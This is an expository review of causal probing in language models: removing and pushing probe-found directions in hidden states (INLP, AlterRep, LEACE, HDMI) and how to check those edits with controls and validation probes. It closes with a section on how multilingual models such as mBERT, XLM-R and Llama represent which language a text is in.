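The function $s$ is 1 for a non-negative number and 0 for a negative one. In $h^+$, it leaves a part alone if that part's probe gives a positive score and reverses it otherwise. In $h^-$, it does the opposite.

In a two-dimensional example, the probe direction is $w = (1, 0)$, the hidden state is $h = (-2, 3)$ and the strength is 3. The part of $h$ along $w$ is $(-2, 0)$, and the rest is $(0, 3)$.

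| Edit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | $(0, 3)$ | $(0, 3)$ |
| Push to the positive side | $(0, 3) - 3 \times (-2, 0)$ | $(6, 3)$ |
| Push to the negative side | $(0, 3) + 3 \times (-2, 0)$ | $(-6, 3)$ |

The state was already on the negative side, so the last edit only moves it further from the boundary. With a strength of 1, the positive push would give the mirror image, $(2, 3)$. Since the directions are at right angles, changing the part along one doesn't alter another probe's score. Every score therefore ends up on the chosen side, unless it was exactly zero before the edit. The size of the push depends on the original score, so with a strength of 3, a positive push would move a state at $(-0.1, 3)$ only to $(0.3, 3)$.

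If removing a property lowers accuracy by more than the controls do, the model relied on it for the task. If pushing the property towards one value changes the prediction in the way that value implies, the property influences the prediction. Pushing is a more specific test, because random damage can easily lower accuracy but is less likely to favour one particular wrong answer.

Removing a property can be the first step in changing it to another value. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) maps each class of hidden states onto a shared distribution, so that the class is no longer readable, and then maps the result back to any class. In the simplest case, this means subtracting the average of the state's own class and adding the average of another. For example, if the Spanish average is (2, 1) and the English average is (−2, −1), a Spanish state at (3, 1) becomes (1, 0) after removal and (−1, −1) as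 its English counterpart. The full method can also remove nonlinear information, but a classifier must first predict the class of each state, and its mistakes make the removal incomplete.

### An experiment with relative clauses

Ravfogel and colleagues tested AlterRep on a rule of English grammar. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the verb should be "is" because its subject is "skater". The words "the officers love" are a relative clause, which here describes "skater". If BERT uses the boundary of that clause to choose the verb, an edit that makes the blank seem to be inside the clause should shift BERT towards "are", which matches "officers". The opposite edit should shift it towards "is".

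To find the relevant directions, they trained probes to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The sentences came from templates for five types of relative clause, with matched sentences such as these:

- My cousin that liked the book hated movies.
- My cousin liked the book and hated movies.

The word "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first sentence, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words. All the verbs were in the past tense and had the same form in the singular and plural, which made the probes less likely to pick up the number of the verb. If they had picked it up, the edit could have changed "is" to "are" directly.

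The researchers used eight INLP directions and a strength of 4, and edited the hidden state of the masked verb in one layer at a time. They measured the probability of error between the two verb forms:

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{p(\text{wrong form})}{p(\text{wrong form}) + p(\text{right form})}$$

In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, shifting the verb's representation toward "inside" the clause in layers 5 to 8 of BERT-base raised the error rate, by up to 14 percentage points in layer 7. Shifting it toward "outside" in layers 5 and 6 lowered the error rate by at most 2 points, which was within the uncertainty. The error rate was originally only 8 per cent, so there was little room for improvement. In the sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the shift toward "outside" lowered the error rate by up to 16 points.

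The controls support the grammatical interpretation. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along ten sets of random directions caused only small changes, which did not fit the predictions. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the others, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent part of the boundary in a way that the different types share. At strength 8, and to a lesser degree at 6, however, errors also rose in sentences where the edit should have had no effect.

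The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate in every layer after the embeddings, yet only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effect. The other layers may still play a part. BERT may already have determined the verb's number by the last layers. After an edit to an early layer, it may recover the boundary from the surrounding words, whose hidden states the researchers did not edit. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that later nonlinear layers may transform an edit in ways that a linear method cannot account for, so they give more weight to positive results than to negative ones.

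Larger and smaller versions of BERT gave similar but weaker support. In BERT-large, the predicted changes appeared in layers 12 to 17 of 24. In three smaller models, one or two layers responded as predicted when the researchers edited the verb's representation to mark it as inside the clause, although random edits also had larger effects than in BERT-base. The smallest model, with two layers, showed no such response.

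### Editing without a probe

A probe's boundary may not match the directions that the model itself uses. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid the problem with HDMI, which needs no probe to make the edit. The user chooses two words that express different values of the property. In "The key ___ on the table", these could be "is" for a singular subject and "are" for a plural one. HDMI computes the gap between their logits,

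$$\mathcal{L}(h) = u_{\text{are}}(h) - u_{\text{is}}(h)$$

and repeatedly moves the hidden state along the gradient, with a step size $\eta$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\, \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h)$$

In the last layer, the gradient is the model's output vector for "are" minus its output vector for "is". This difference is the same in every sentence, so the edit always makes "are" more likely relative to "is", even in a model that ignores whether the subject is singular or plural.

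A changed prediction is therefore not evidence that the model used the property. For version B of the sentiment classifier, the logit's gradient is (3, −1), so HDMI would make a review more positive mainly by changing its tone. It would also succeed on version A, which doesn't use language. AlterRep avoids this circularity because its probes learn the property from labelled examples rather than from the output the researcher wants to explain.

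Khorasani and colleagues judge HDMI by the edited state instead of the model's output. They train separate probes to check whether the state is now classified as plural and whether the classification of an unrelated property is unchanged. This tests how well the edit changes what probes can detect, which may differ from what the model uses. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the features that ranked high only for their truth probe, the probe's reading shifted by 24 per cent. Deleting the shared features flipped more answers but shifted the reading by 5 per cent.

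## Whether an edit changes only the property it targets

An edit to a hidden state is informative about a property only if it changes that property and little else. INLP and AlterRep take their directions from a probe, and a probe can learn a direction that also encodes other properties.

### How a probe learns the wrong direction

If most Spanish reviews in a dataset are favourable, a probe can predict a review's language more accurately by also using its tone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use the tone even when the language feature alone would give perfect accuracy.

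The chosen conditions favour the probe. Each property has its own numbers in the hidden state, and a linear boundary on the language numbers separates the two languages completely. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which finds the boundary furthest from the nearest points. (Ordinary logistic training approaches the same boundary if the data are linearly separable and training runs long enough.) The failure also requires tone to predict language among the points nearest to the ideal boundary. Making the boundary depend partly on tone then moves it further from those points, so training produces a boundary that uses both properties.

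The invented sentiment classifier illustrates this if we vary the strength of the language number. Version A computes its logit as $3h_1$, where $h_1$ is tone, and doesn't use the language number $h_2$.

| Review | Hidden state | Logit in A | State after removal | Logit in A after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, favourable | (1, 1) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Spanish, hostile | (−1, 3) | −3 | (−2, 2) | −6 |
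| English, hostile | (−1, −1) | −3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| English, favourable | (1, −3) | 3 | (2, −2) | 6 |

Each language has one favourable and one hostile review, so tone does not predict language overall. A probe with the direction (0, 1) would use language alone, and the nearest points would be 1 away from its boundary. With the direction (1, 1), all four points are 1.41 away, so the max-margin probe gives tone and language equal weight.

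Projecting out (1, 1) turns the first number into $(h_1 - h_2)/2$. The logit of version A becomes $1.5h_1 - 1.5h_2$, so a classifier that ignored language now penalises Spanish. It also can't classify two of the four reviews, and a researcher could mistake this loss of accuracy for evidence that the original classifier used language. A second round of INLP would remove the one remaining direction and set every state to zero.

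Mean projection would avoid the error here, because the averages for the two languages, (0, 2) and (0, −2), differ only in the language number. But it too would fail if Spanish reviews were more favourable on average.

Kumar and colleagues looked for the same failure in trained networks. They trained classifiers only on texts in which an unwanted property always had the same value, so the property could not help with the task. Removing it with INLP should therefore not change the classifiers' accuracy. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted property was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two sets of tweets, where the unwanted properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60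 per cent.

Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted property was sentence length. When INLP began to lower accuracy, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal.

### What random directions can rule out

*Amnesic Probing* used two controls, but version A would pass both. The first control removes a random direction instead of the targeted one. Removing one random direction from a state with hundreds of numbers would hardly affect tone, so the targeted removal would look much more damaging. The second control gives the language labels back, which would restore the accuracy. If the label is 1 for Spanish and −1 for English, adding it to the first number of each edited state gives 1, −1, −1 and 1, which classifies all four reviews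 correctly. The labels help because the edit mixed language into tone, and a retrained output layer can use them to undo the mixing.

Removing random directions is a better test for indiscriminate damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared three removal methods with random removal of the same number of directions. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1 per cent before any removal. The second figure in each cell is the accuracy after random removal.

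| Property removed | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For the first two properties, INLP removed 779 and 765 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional states. (The count can exceed 768 because the directions overlap.) Removing so many would hide a real effect, so INLP's failure to beat random removal is no evidence that BERT doesn't use these properties.

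The INLP results also vary between runs. In the original experiment, removing the 45 parts of speech did far more damage than random removal, but when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it, random removal did more damage. They attribute the difference largely to random factors in INLP's training, which affect how many rounds it needs.

Mean projection and LEACE pass the control in all three cases, but the control matches only the number of directions removed, not the size of the change. After mean projection removed grammatical roles, the average cosine similarity between the edited and original states was 0.83 (1 means they point the same way), compared with 0.97 after random removal. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from a larger change to the states. INLP's removal of the 12 parts of speech is a fairer comparison because the similarities were close, at 0.80 and 0.83, and the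 targeted removal still reduced accuracy by 17 points more than the random one.

### Scoring the edit itself

A more direct check is to examine the edited state before looking at the model's output. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* with *validation probes*, which they trained on separate data from the probes that guide the edits. They chose data in which the target property and the other property were independent, so that a validation probe would be less likely to confuse them.

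*Intervention completeness* is how fully the edit changes the target property. It compares the validation probe's output with the ideal output, using the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let $\hat P$ be the probe's output after the edit. The ideal output $P^*$ for a push gives the chosen value a probability of 1. For a removal, the ideal is the uniform distribution $U$ over the property's $k$ values:

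$$C_{\text{push}} = 1 - \text{TV}(\hat P, P^*), \qquad C_{\text{removal}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\text{TV}(\hat P, U)$$

*Selectivity* is how far the edit leaves another property alone. It compares a second probe's output before the edit, $Q$, with its output afterwards, $\hat Q$, and divides by the largest possible change, $m$. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{TV}(\hat Q, Q)}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

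For example, an edit might push the subject's number to plural in "The boy with the keys ___ the door". If the validation probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, intervention completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the other noun, "keys", is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the distance is 0.2 and the largest possible change is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 1.65 = 0.82. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and an intervention completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

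Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with Wikipedia sentences of this kind. RLACE searches for the smallest set of directions to remove so that linear probes can no longer detect a property. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change a state by following the gradient of a probe that is a small neural network, so they can also change properties that the model encodes nonlinearly. The table gives each method's scores in the last layer, at the strength where the method was most reliable.

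| Method | Type of edit | Intervention completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear push | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear push | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear push | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Nonlinear push | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

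With every method, a stronger edit changes the target more fully but also disturbs the other noun more, so one score improves as the other worsens. The three nonlinear pushes were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, while the removal methods came last in nearly every layer. The effects in the relative-clause experiment came from AlterRep edits in layers 5 to 8, where a nonlinear push might have been more reliable.

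INLP and AlterRep used the same probes here, so the gap between their scores comes from how each method uses the probes' directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number. A probe trained only on singular and plural subjects may respond unpredictably to a hidden state that encodes neither.

Intervention completeness can also be low when an edit has removed the information. If the probe classified every edited state as singular with full confidence, it would be getting no information about the subject from those states, yet completeness would be 0 because the output is not an even split. Low scores for INLP and RLACE are therefore weaker evidence of leftover information than they seem.

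AlterRep's high score may be misleading for a different reason. Before the edit, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 per cent of the time, and AlterRep lowered this by nearly 100 percentage points for most strengths of the edit. But when BERT is so accurate, the subject's grammatical number in the last layer is almost indistinguishable from the number of the verb BERT is about to predict. An edit there may flip the answer directly, without changing anything that BERT used to reach it.

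The same weakness affects the scores for HDMI, which moves a state along the gradient of the model's own logits. Khorasani and colleagues used the same measures and the same collection of sentences to compare it with AlterRep on two next-token models:

| Model | Method | Intervention completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
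| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |

HDMI's advantage is almost entirely in selectivity. It also did better on most of the other grammatical tests, though AlterRep beat it on Llama in two tests of sentences where a word such as "what" stands for something missing later in the sentence. These edits were in the last layer, where raising the logit of a plural verb almost inevitably makes the state look plural to a probe. We should therefore expect HDMI to have high intervention completeness whether or not the model uses the property.

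Selectivity also covers only the properties that someone has trained a probe for. These experiments covered one such property, the grammatical number of another noun.

### Side effects in generated text

Comparing whole texts can reveal side effects that nobody thought to probe for. The difficulty is that a language model samples its words at random, so two runs differ even without an edit. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, solved this by separating the randomness from the model. Sampling from the softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding a random number $g_i$ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each logit $u_i$ and choosing the largest total:

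$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i\,(u_i + g_i)$$

Suppose "cherry" and "pizza" have logits of 5 and 4, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. Adding them gives totals of 5.2 and 4.5, so the model outputs "cherry". If an edit raises the logit of "pizza" to 4.9, its total becomes 5.4, and the model outputs "pizza" with the same random numbers. For an existing text, the method draws random numbers that would have produced it, then generates the text again with the edited model. If the edit doesn't change the logits, the new text is identical to the original.

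The researchers applied this to 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences for each edit. The most precise edits changed one fact in the weights of GPT2-XL, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome, but they still changed the unrelated texts by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by edit distance in characters. Edits that shifted hidden states towards another gender or towards honesty changed the texts more. Part of the change accumulates as the model writes, because one different word alters the context for every later word. Changes don't accumulate this way in an edit to a single masked word, so these distances overstate the side effects to expect there.

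The Louvre edit was also incomplete. Of 75 regenerated sentences about the museum, 54.6 per cent placed it in Rome and 45.4 per cent still placed it in Paris. When the city changed, other details often changed too. In one sentence, the founding changed from 1308 under "Bernard le Gendre" to 1108 under "Pope Hadrian". Such changes could be side effects of the edit or could come from associations the model already had with Rome.

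### When the prediction changes

A changed prediction is evidence that the model uses a property only if nothing else in the edit could have caused the change. In the example of the four reviews, AlterRep with the direction (1, 1) and a strength of 1 would push the favourable Spanish review from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The logit of version A would fall from 3 to −3, although A doesn't use language. A validation probe for tone would show that the push changes tone as much as language. It also helps to include cases where the edit should have no effect, as the relative-clause experiment did with sentences whose two nouns had the same number.

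Even a selective edit can produce a state that the model never reaches on real text. This is the same problem as with deleted words, but inside the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate it with a small circuit that has three ReLU units. Its score is the sum of their outputs, and any score above zero means class A. The edit adds the difference between the class averages to a state from class B:

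| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edit produces the expected answer, but through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. The circuit never uses that unit to recognise class A, so the edit's success is little evidence of how the circuit normally recognises that class. An unnatural state is not a problem, however, if its unusual part lies in a direction that the later layers ignore, because that part has no effect on the output.

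Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this might happen in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so Liu and Chen could switch them off after an edit to see whether the edit's success depended on them. The distance between the edited state and natural states did not identify the false successes. In a task about "he" and "she", false successes tended to be closer to natural states than real successes were.

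A better check was to hold the later units within the range they have on real prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard edits depended heavily on units outside this range. This is reassuring for edits based on class averages, which were among those tested, but AlterRep was not tested. The check detected 80 to 94 per cent of false successes when a planted pathway pushed single units outside their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination of units was unusual.

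Edits optimised to change the output carried the greatest risk. Distributed alignment search learns a direction by training it to produce the desired answer. In the pronoun task, when a planted pathway acted through units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of this method's successes relied mainly on that pathway. HDMI is also guided by the output, so its edits may carry the same risk.

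### When the prediction stays the same

If an edit doesn't change the prediction, the model may not use the property, or it may use a representation of the property that the edit didn't change. Suppose a state stores the language of the text twice, in two numbers that always agree. A probe that reads the first number has perfect accuracy, but flipping that number has no effect on a model that uses only the second. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) reports that language models store syntax redundantly. Hiding a random part of the state during training makes the probe use several copies, and edits guided by such probes typically had larger effects.

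Linear methods can also miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly. Suppose Spanish words lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and English words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, yet a later layer could recover the language by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign. Nonlinear methods can remove some information that linear methods miss, but they offer fewer guarantees. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that existing methods do not make clear whether a property is gone or merely harder to recover.

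Later parts of the network can also hide an effect. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 1. Deleting the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes the apparent self-repair of language models to later components that were already offsetting part of the deleted component's effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backup components that become important only after the main ones are deleted. Both studies deleted components rather than properties, but an edited property passes through the same later layers.

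A null result, where an edit doesn't change the model's predictions, is most informative when validation probes, including nonlinear ones, confirm that the edit changed the property, and when the same kind of edit does change predictions in a task that certainly depends on the property. Even then, the result applies only to the layer and position edited, since the model may recover the property from other words.

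If the edit fails these checks, neither outcome is evidence about the model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) follows this rule in a study of whether a model's written reasoning contains an early decision about the answer. The intervention failed a test the researchers had set in advance, so they declared the result uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion.

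## Counterfactual probing of language identity

Language identity suits counterfactual probing because a word's language is easy to check and translations supply pairs of words that share a meaning but differ in language. A multilingual model must also keep track of the language, since the word after "I ate a" should be "cherry" rather than "cereza". Srinivasan and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether two such models rely on language information that a linear classifier can detect, and whether changing that information would turn a prediction into its translation.

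### Earlier attempts to separate language from meaning

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, tested the idea that a hidden state is the sum of two parts, one common to all text in a language and one that carries meaning in any language. They subtracted each language's average vector from the vectors of its sentences, which should remove the language part completely if it is the same in every sentence. For mBERT, however, a classifier's accuracy at telling 73 languages apart fell only from 96.0 to 85.3 per cent. This is surprisingly high, because the LEACE proof shows that a linear classifier cannot tell languages apart when their average vectors are equal. Either the averages were inexact or the classifier was not purely linear.

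*It's not Greek to mBERT* (Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used 20 rounds of INLP to find directions that distinguish 15 languages. It then removed these directions from mBERT's last hidden states for words in English sentences, and from the output vectors that the model compares those states with. The share of English words among the top ten predictions fell from 78 to 41 per cent, but the predictions mostly kept the original word's meaning. For "mother", the Russian and Greek words for "mother" replaced the predictions "mary", "true" and "the". However, the original English words were visible in the input, so mBERT did not have to work out their meaning from context.

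Gonen and colleagues also translated single words by subtracting the average English vector from an English word's output vector and adding the average vector of another language. The right translation was among the ten nearest words 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the unaltered vector. Prompting mBERT to complete "The word … in … is" did better, at 70 per cent, so the vector method recovers only some of what the model encodes about translation.

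### Pushing the blank towards another language

Srinivasan and colleagues studied mBERT and XLM-R, a similar model that covers 100 languages. In the first experiment, they paired English with Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Korean. For each pair, they trained linear classifiers on the last layer's hidden states for 1,500 sentences per language, with 15 per cent of the tokens masked. They then masked one word in each test sentence, pushed the hidden state at the blank towards one of the two languages with a strength of 3, and compared the log probabilities of five words before and after. For "I ate a ____" and a push towards Spanish, the comparison looks like this:

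| Word | Example | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Original word | cherry | Falls |
| Its translation | cereza | Rises |
| Random English word | window | Falls |
| Random Spanish word | lápiz (pencil) | Rises |
| Random word from a third language | a Finnish word | None |

In the second experiment, the researchers trained the classifiers on mixed-language text, which they made by replacing 30 per cent of the words in each sentence with dictionary translations. They used all three pairings of English, Hindi and Korean. Each test sentence stated a fact with the answer missing. Each pair had between 6,496 and 14,204 test sentences, compared with at most 243 per language in the first experiment.

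The next table gives the percentage of words that moved in the expected direction. In each cell, the first figure is for the word that fits the sentence (the original or its translation) and the second is for a random word of the same language.

| Push towards | Words measured | Expected | mBERT, first | XLM-R, first | mBERT, second | XLM-R, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other language | Other language | Rise | 98 / 98 | 92 / 92 | 98 / 98 | 95 / 86 |
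| Other language | Sentence's language | Fall | 98 / 93 | 99 / 96 | 90 / 87 | 99 / 96 |
| Sentence's language | Other language | Fall | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Sentence's language | Sentence's language | Rise | 54 / 77 | 36 / 62 | 46 / 64 | 41 / 37 |

Pushing towards the other language nearly always made that language's words more likely. The results were similar for Spanish, which shares a script with English, and Hindi, which does not. Pushing an English sentence further towards English did little to raise the right answer, which usually ranked near the top already.

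The row labels above differ from the paper's, which are easy to misread. The paper's results table marks some words as "opposite", meaning that the push is away from their language, as the paper's prose confirms. A reader could take the label to mean words of the opposite language, which would swap the first two rows. On mBERT, translations and random words both rose in 98 per cent of cases, but with the rows swapped, random words would seem to rise in only 93 per cent.

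The figures for third-language words are harder to interpret. For mBERT, the paper's table gives 66 per cent for a push towards the other language and 10 per cent for a push towards the sentence's own. According to the text, these words fell in 66 per cent of cases under the first push and 90 per cent under the second, which matches the table only if the column counts falls for the first push and rises for the second. If the column counts the same thing for both, third-language words mostly rose under one of the pushes, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they rose under neither. The changes were not random, though the paper describes them as small.

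If a push from English towards Spanish also makes Finnish words more likely, the classifier has partly learned "not English" rather than "Spanish". A fall in the probability of Finnish words is less informative, because probabilities must sum to one and a large rise for Spanish words lowers everything else. Comparing the Spanish word's gain directly with the Finnish word's would avoid that problem.

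### Why a translation need not gain more than a random word

Srinivasan and colleagues reasoned that if the languages share representations of meaning, "cereza" might rise more than "lápiz". They found no such advantage and concluded that the push moves the model towards words that are common in Spanish in general. In one sentence, a wandering cat "came to a ____", and mBERT's top predictions before the push included "friend", "house" and "dream". After the push they included "la", "del" and "más", all very common in Spanish, but not "casa", the word for "house".

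The lack of an advantage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that perfectly separated meaning from language would also lack it. Suppose a word's logit is the sum of two numbers. The first, for meaning, is 5 if the word names something edible and 0 otherwise. The second, for language, is 2 if the word matches the language of the hidden state and -2 if it doesn't.

| Word | Before the push | After the push | Change |
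|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| cereza | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| pencil | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| lápiz | −2 | 2 | +4 |

Both Spanish words gain 4, yet "cereza" is now the top prediction, so the push has produced a perfect translation. This can be seen from the ranking of the Spanish words after the push, but not from the gain. Gonen and colleagues measured such rankings, which is one reason their success at translation does not contradict the later result. They also edited the vectors of known words, whereas the blank's hidden state depends on what mBERT infers from the sentence.

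The percentages also measure how often a word rose, not how far, so they can't show a difference in size when both are 98 per cent. The only clear gap is for XLM-R in the second experiment, where translations rose in 95 per cent of cases and random words in 86 per cent.

### What "a language-specific and a language-general component" means

Srinivasan and colleagues take their results as further evidence that both models have a language-specific and a language-general component. The experiment gives stronger evidence for the language-specific component. It shows that a few directions in the last hidden state affect which language's words become likely, but nobody showed that the rest of the state is the same across languages.

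Some language information remained in the representation after INLP. The researchers stopped after four rounds in the first experiment and 16 in the second, so that the right word would usually stay among the model's top 100 predictions. Reducing the classifier to chance would have taken about 32 rounds on XLM-R, after which the model produced gibberish. That could mean that language is entangled with everything else the model represents. It could also be a fault of INLP, since LEACE needs to remove only one direction for a property with two values. Leftover information is less of a problem for pushing the representation than for removing language from it, because a push only has to move the representation along the directions INLP has found. However, the remaining representation can't be treated as language-neutral.

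Language is hard to remove from newer models too. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used maths problems in eleven languages to look for language directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After they projected out ten directions, the accuracy of an existing language probe fell to between 24 and 36 per cent on three of the models. A new probe trained on the edited states was still more than 99.7 per cent accurate, even after they removed up to 100 directions. They found the directions on one set of problems and tested them on another, so removing them might equalise the languages' averages on the first set but not on the second.

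The survey *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) nevertheless cites Srinivasan and colleagues as demonstrating a language-agnostic component, though it would be more cautious to say they demonstrated a language-specific one.

Even that result has an alternative explanation for three of the four language pairs in the first experiment. The English sentences came from an English–Hindi collection, but the Spanish and Finnish ones came from the European Parliament and the Korean ones from web pages. A classifier could therefore partly learn the difference between parliamentary speech and other text, and the researchers did not measure selectivity. The mixed-language experiment makes this unlikely to be the full explanation, because it used sentences containing both languages and gave much the same results.

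The choice of layer limits the conclusion more. As with grammatical number in BERT, an edit in the last layer may change the output directly, so Spanish words could become more likely even if the earlier layers didn't use the sentence's language to make the prediction. The strength of the edit also matters. With stronger edits, words in the language being pushed away kept becoming less likely, but words in the other language gained less and less, and in some cases the right answer became less likely as the model deteriorated.

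In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found the single direction that best separated English from Chinese sentences in each of the 24 layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, a next-token model. Pushing English prompts along this direction in layer 18 made 99.4 per cent of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random push of the same size. Pushes also turned English replies into Spanish, which uses the same script, so the direction does not merely select a script. In the examples, the replies often stayed on topic.

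A push of strength 1 moves a state by the average distance between the two languages, and the comparison with random directions used a strength of 5. The edited states may therefore lie well outside the range that real text produces, though in layer 17 a strength of 3 was enough for 95 per cent Chinese output.

Removing the direction had much less effect than pushing along it. For Chinese prompts, removing it in the early and middle layers did not reduce the share of Chinese characters in the output. Only removal in the last layer did, from 89 to 18 per cent, and the model then wrote mostly in English. Srivastav infers that language is stored redundantly and that English is the default.

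### Whether multilingual models work in English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested whether Llama-2 uses English internally, which is different from defaulting to English in its output. About 90 per cent of the model's training text was English. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. One prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur" ("flower") for the model to translate. On prompts like this, the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers produced no sensible word. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, which overtook it only in the last ten layers.

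Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because English dominated the training. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back, because the logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that lines up with the output vectors, and in the middle layers most of the state did not. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) tested a related idea by copying the last token's hidden state from a German-to-Italian translation prompt into a French-to-Chinese one about a different word, then tracking which concept came out and in which language. It argues from such experiments that models represent concepts independently of language.

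Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked whether the evidence for internal English depends on the probe. They compared two kinds on the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The *geometric* probe fits a bell-shaped cloud to each language's hidden states in a given layer. For a new state, it calculates how likely it is that each cloud produced it.
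- The *decoding* probe turns the state into words with the logit lens or a variant of it. For open-ended text, it generates a short continuation, and a separate classifier identifies the language.

Decoding with the logit lens indicated much more English than the geometry did. The gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's layers, decoding still strongly indicated English, although the geometry already favoured the prompt's language.

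An invented example shows how both probes can be right. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the output layer uses only the first, with positive values favouring English words. Turkish texts cluster around (1, 3) and English texts around (2, −3). The geometric probe measures which texts a state resembles, so it classifies a state at (1, 3) as Turkish. The decoding probe measures which words would follow if the model stopped at that state, so it classifies the same state as English because the first number is positive.

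Each probe also has its own bias. The clouds may reflect a language's script or the way the model splits its words into tokens. The logit lens assumes that the output layer can decode states it was never trained on. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this by being trained to predict the final layer's state from an earlier one, and Bayazit and colleagues found that it assigned more probability to the languages of the task. But Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because a lens trained to anticipate a Chinese answer will tend to favor Chinese even if the state at that layer is closer to English.

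Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot determine which probe is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. More fundamentally, both probes show only what can be read from the model's internal states. Showing that the model uses English internally would require changing the English part of a middle layer and finding that the answer changes as a result.

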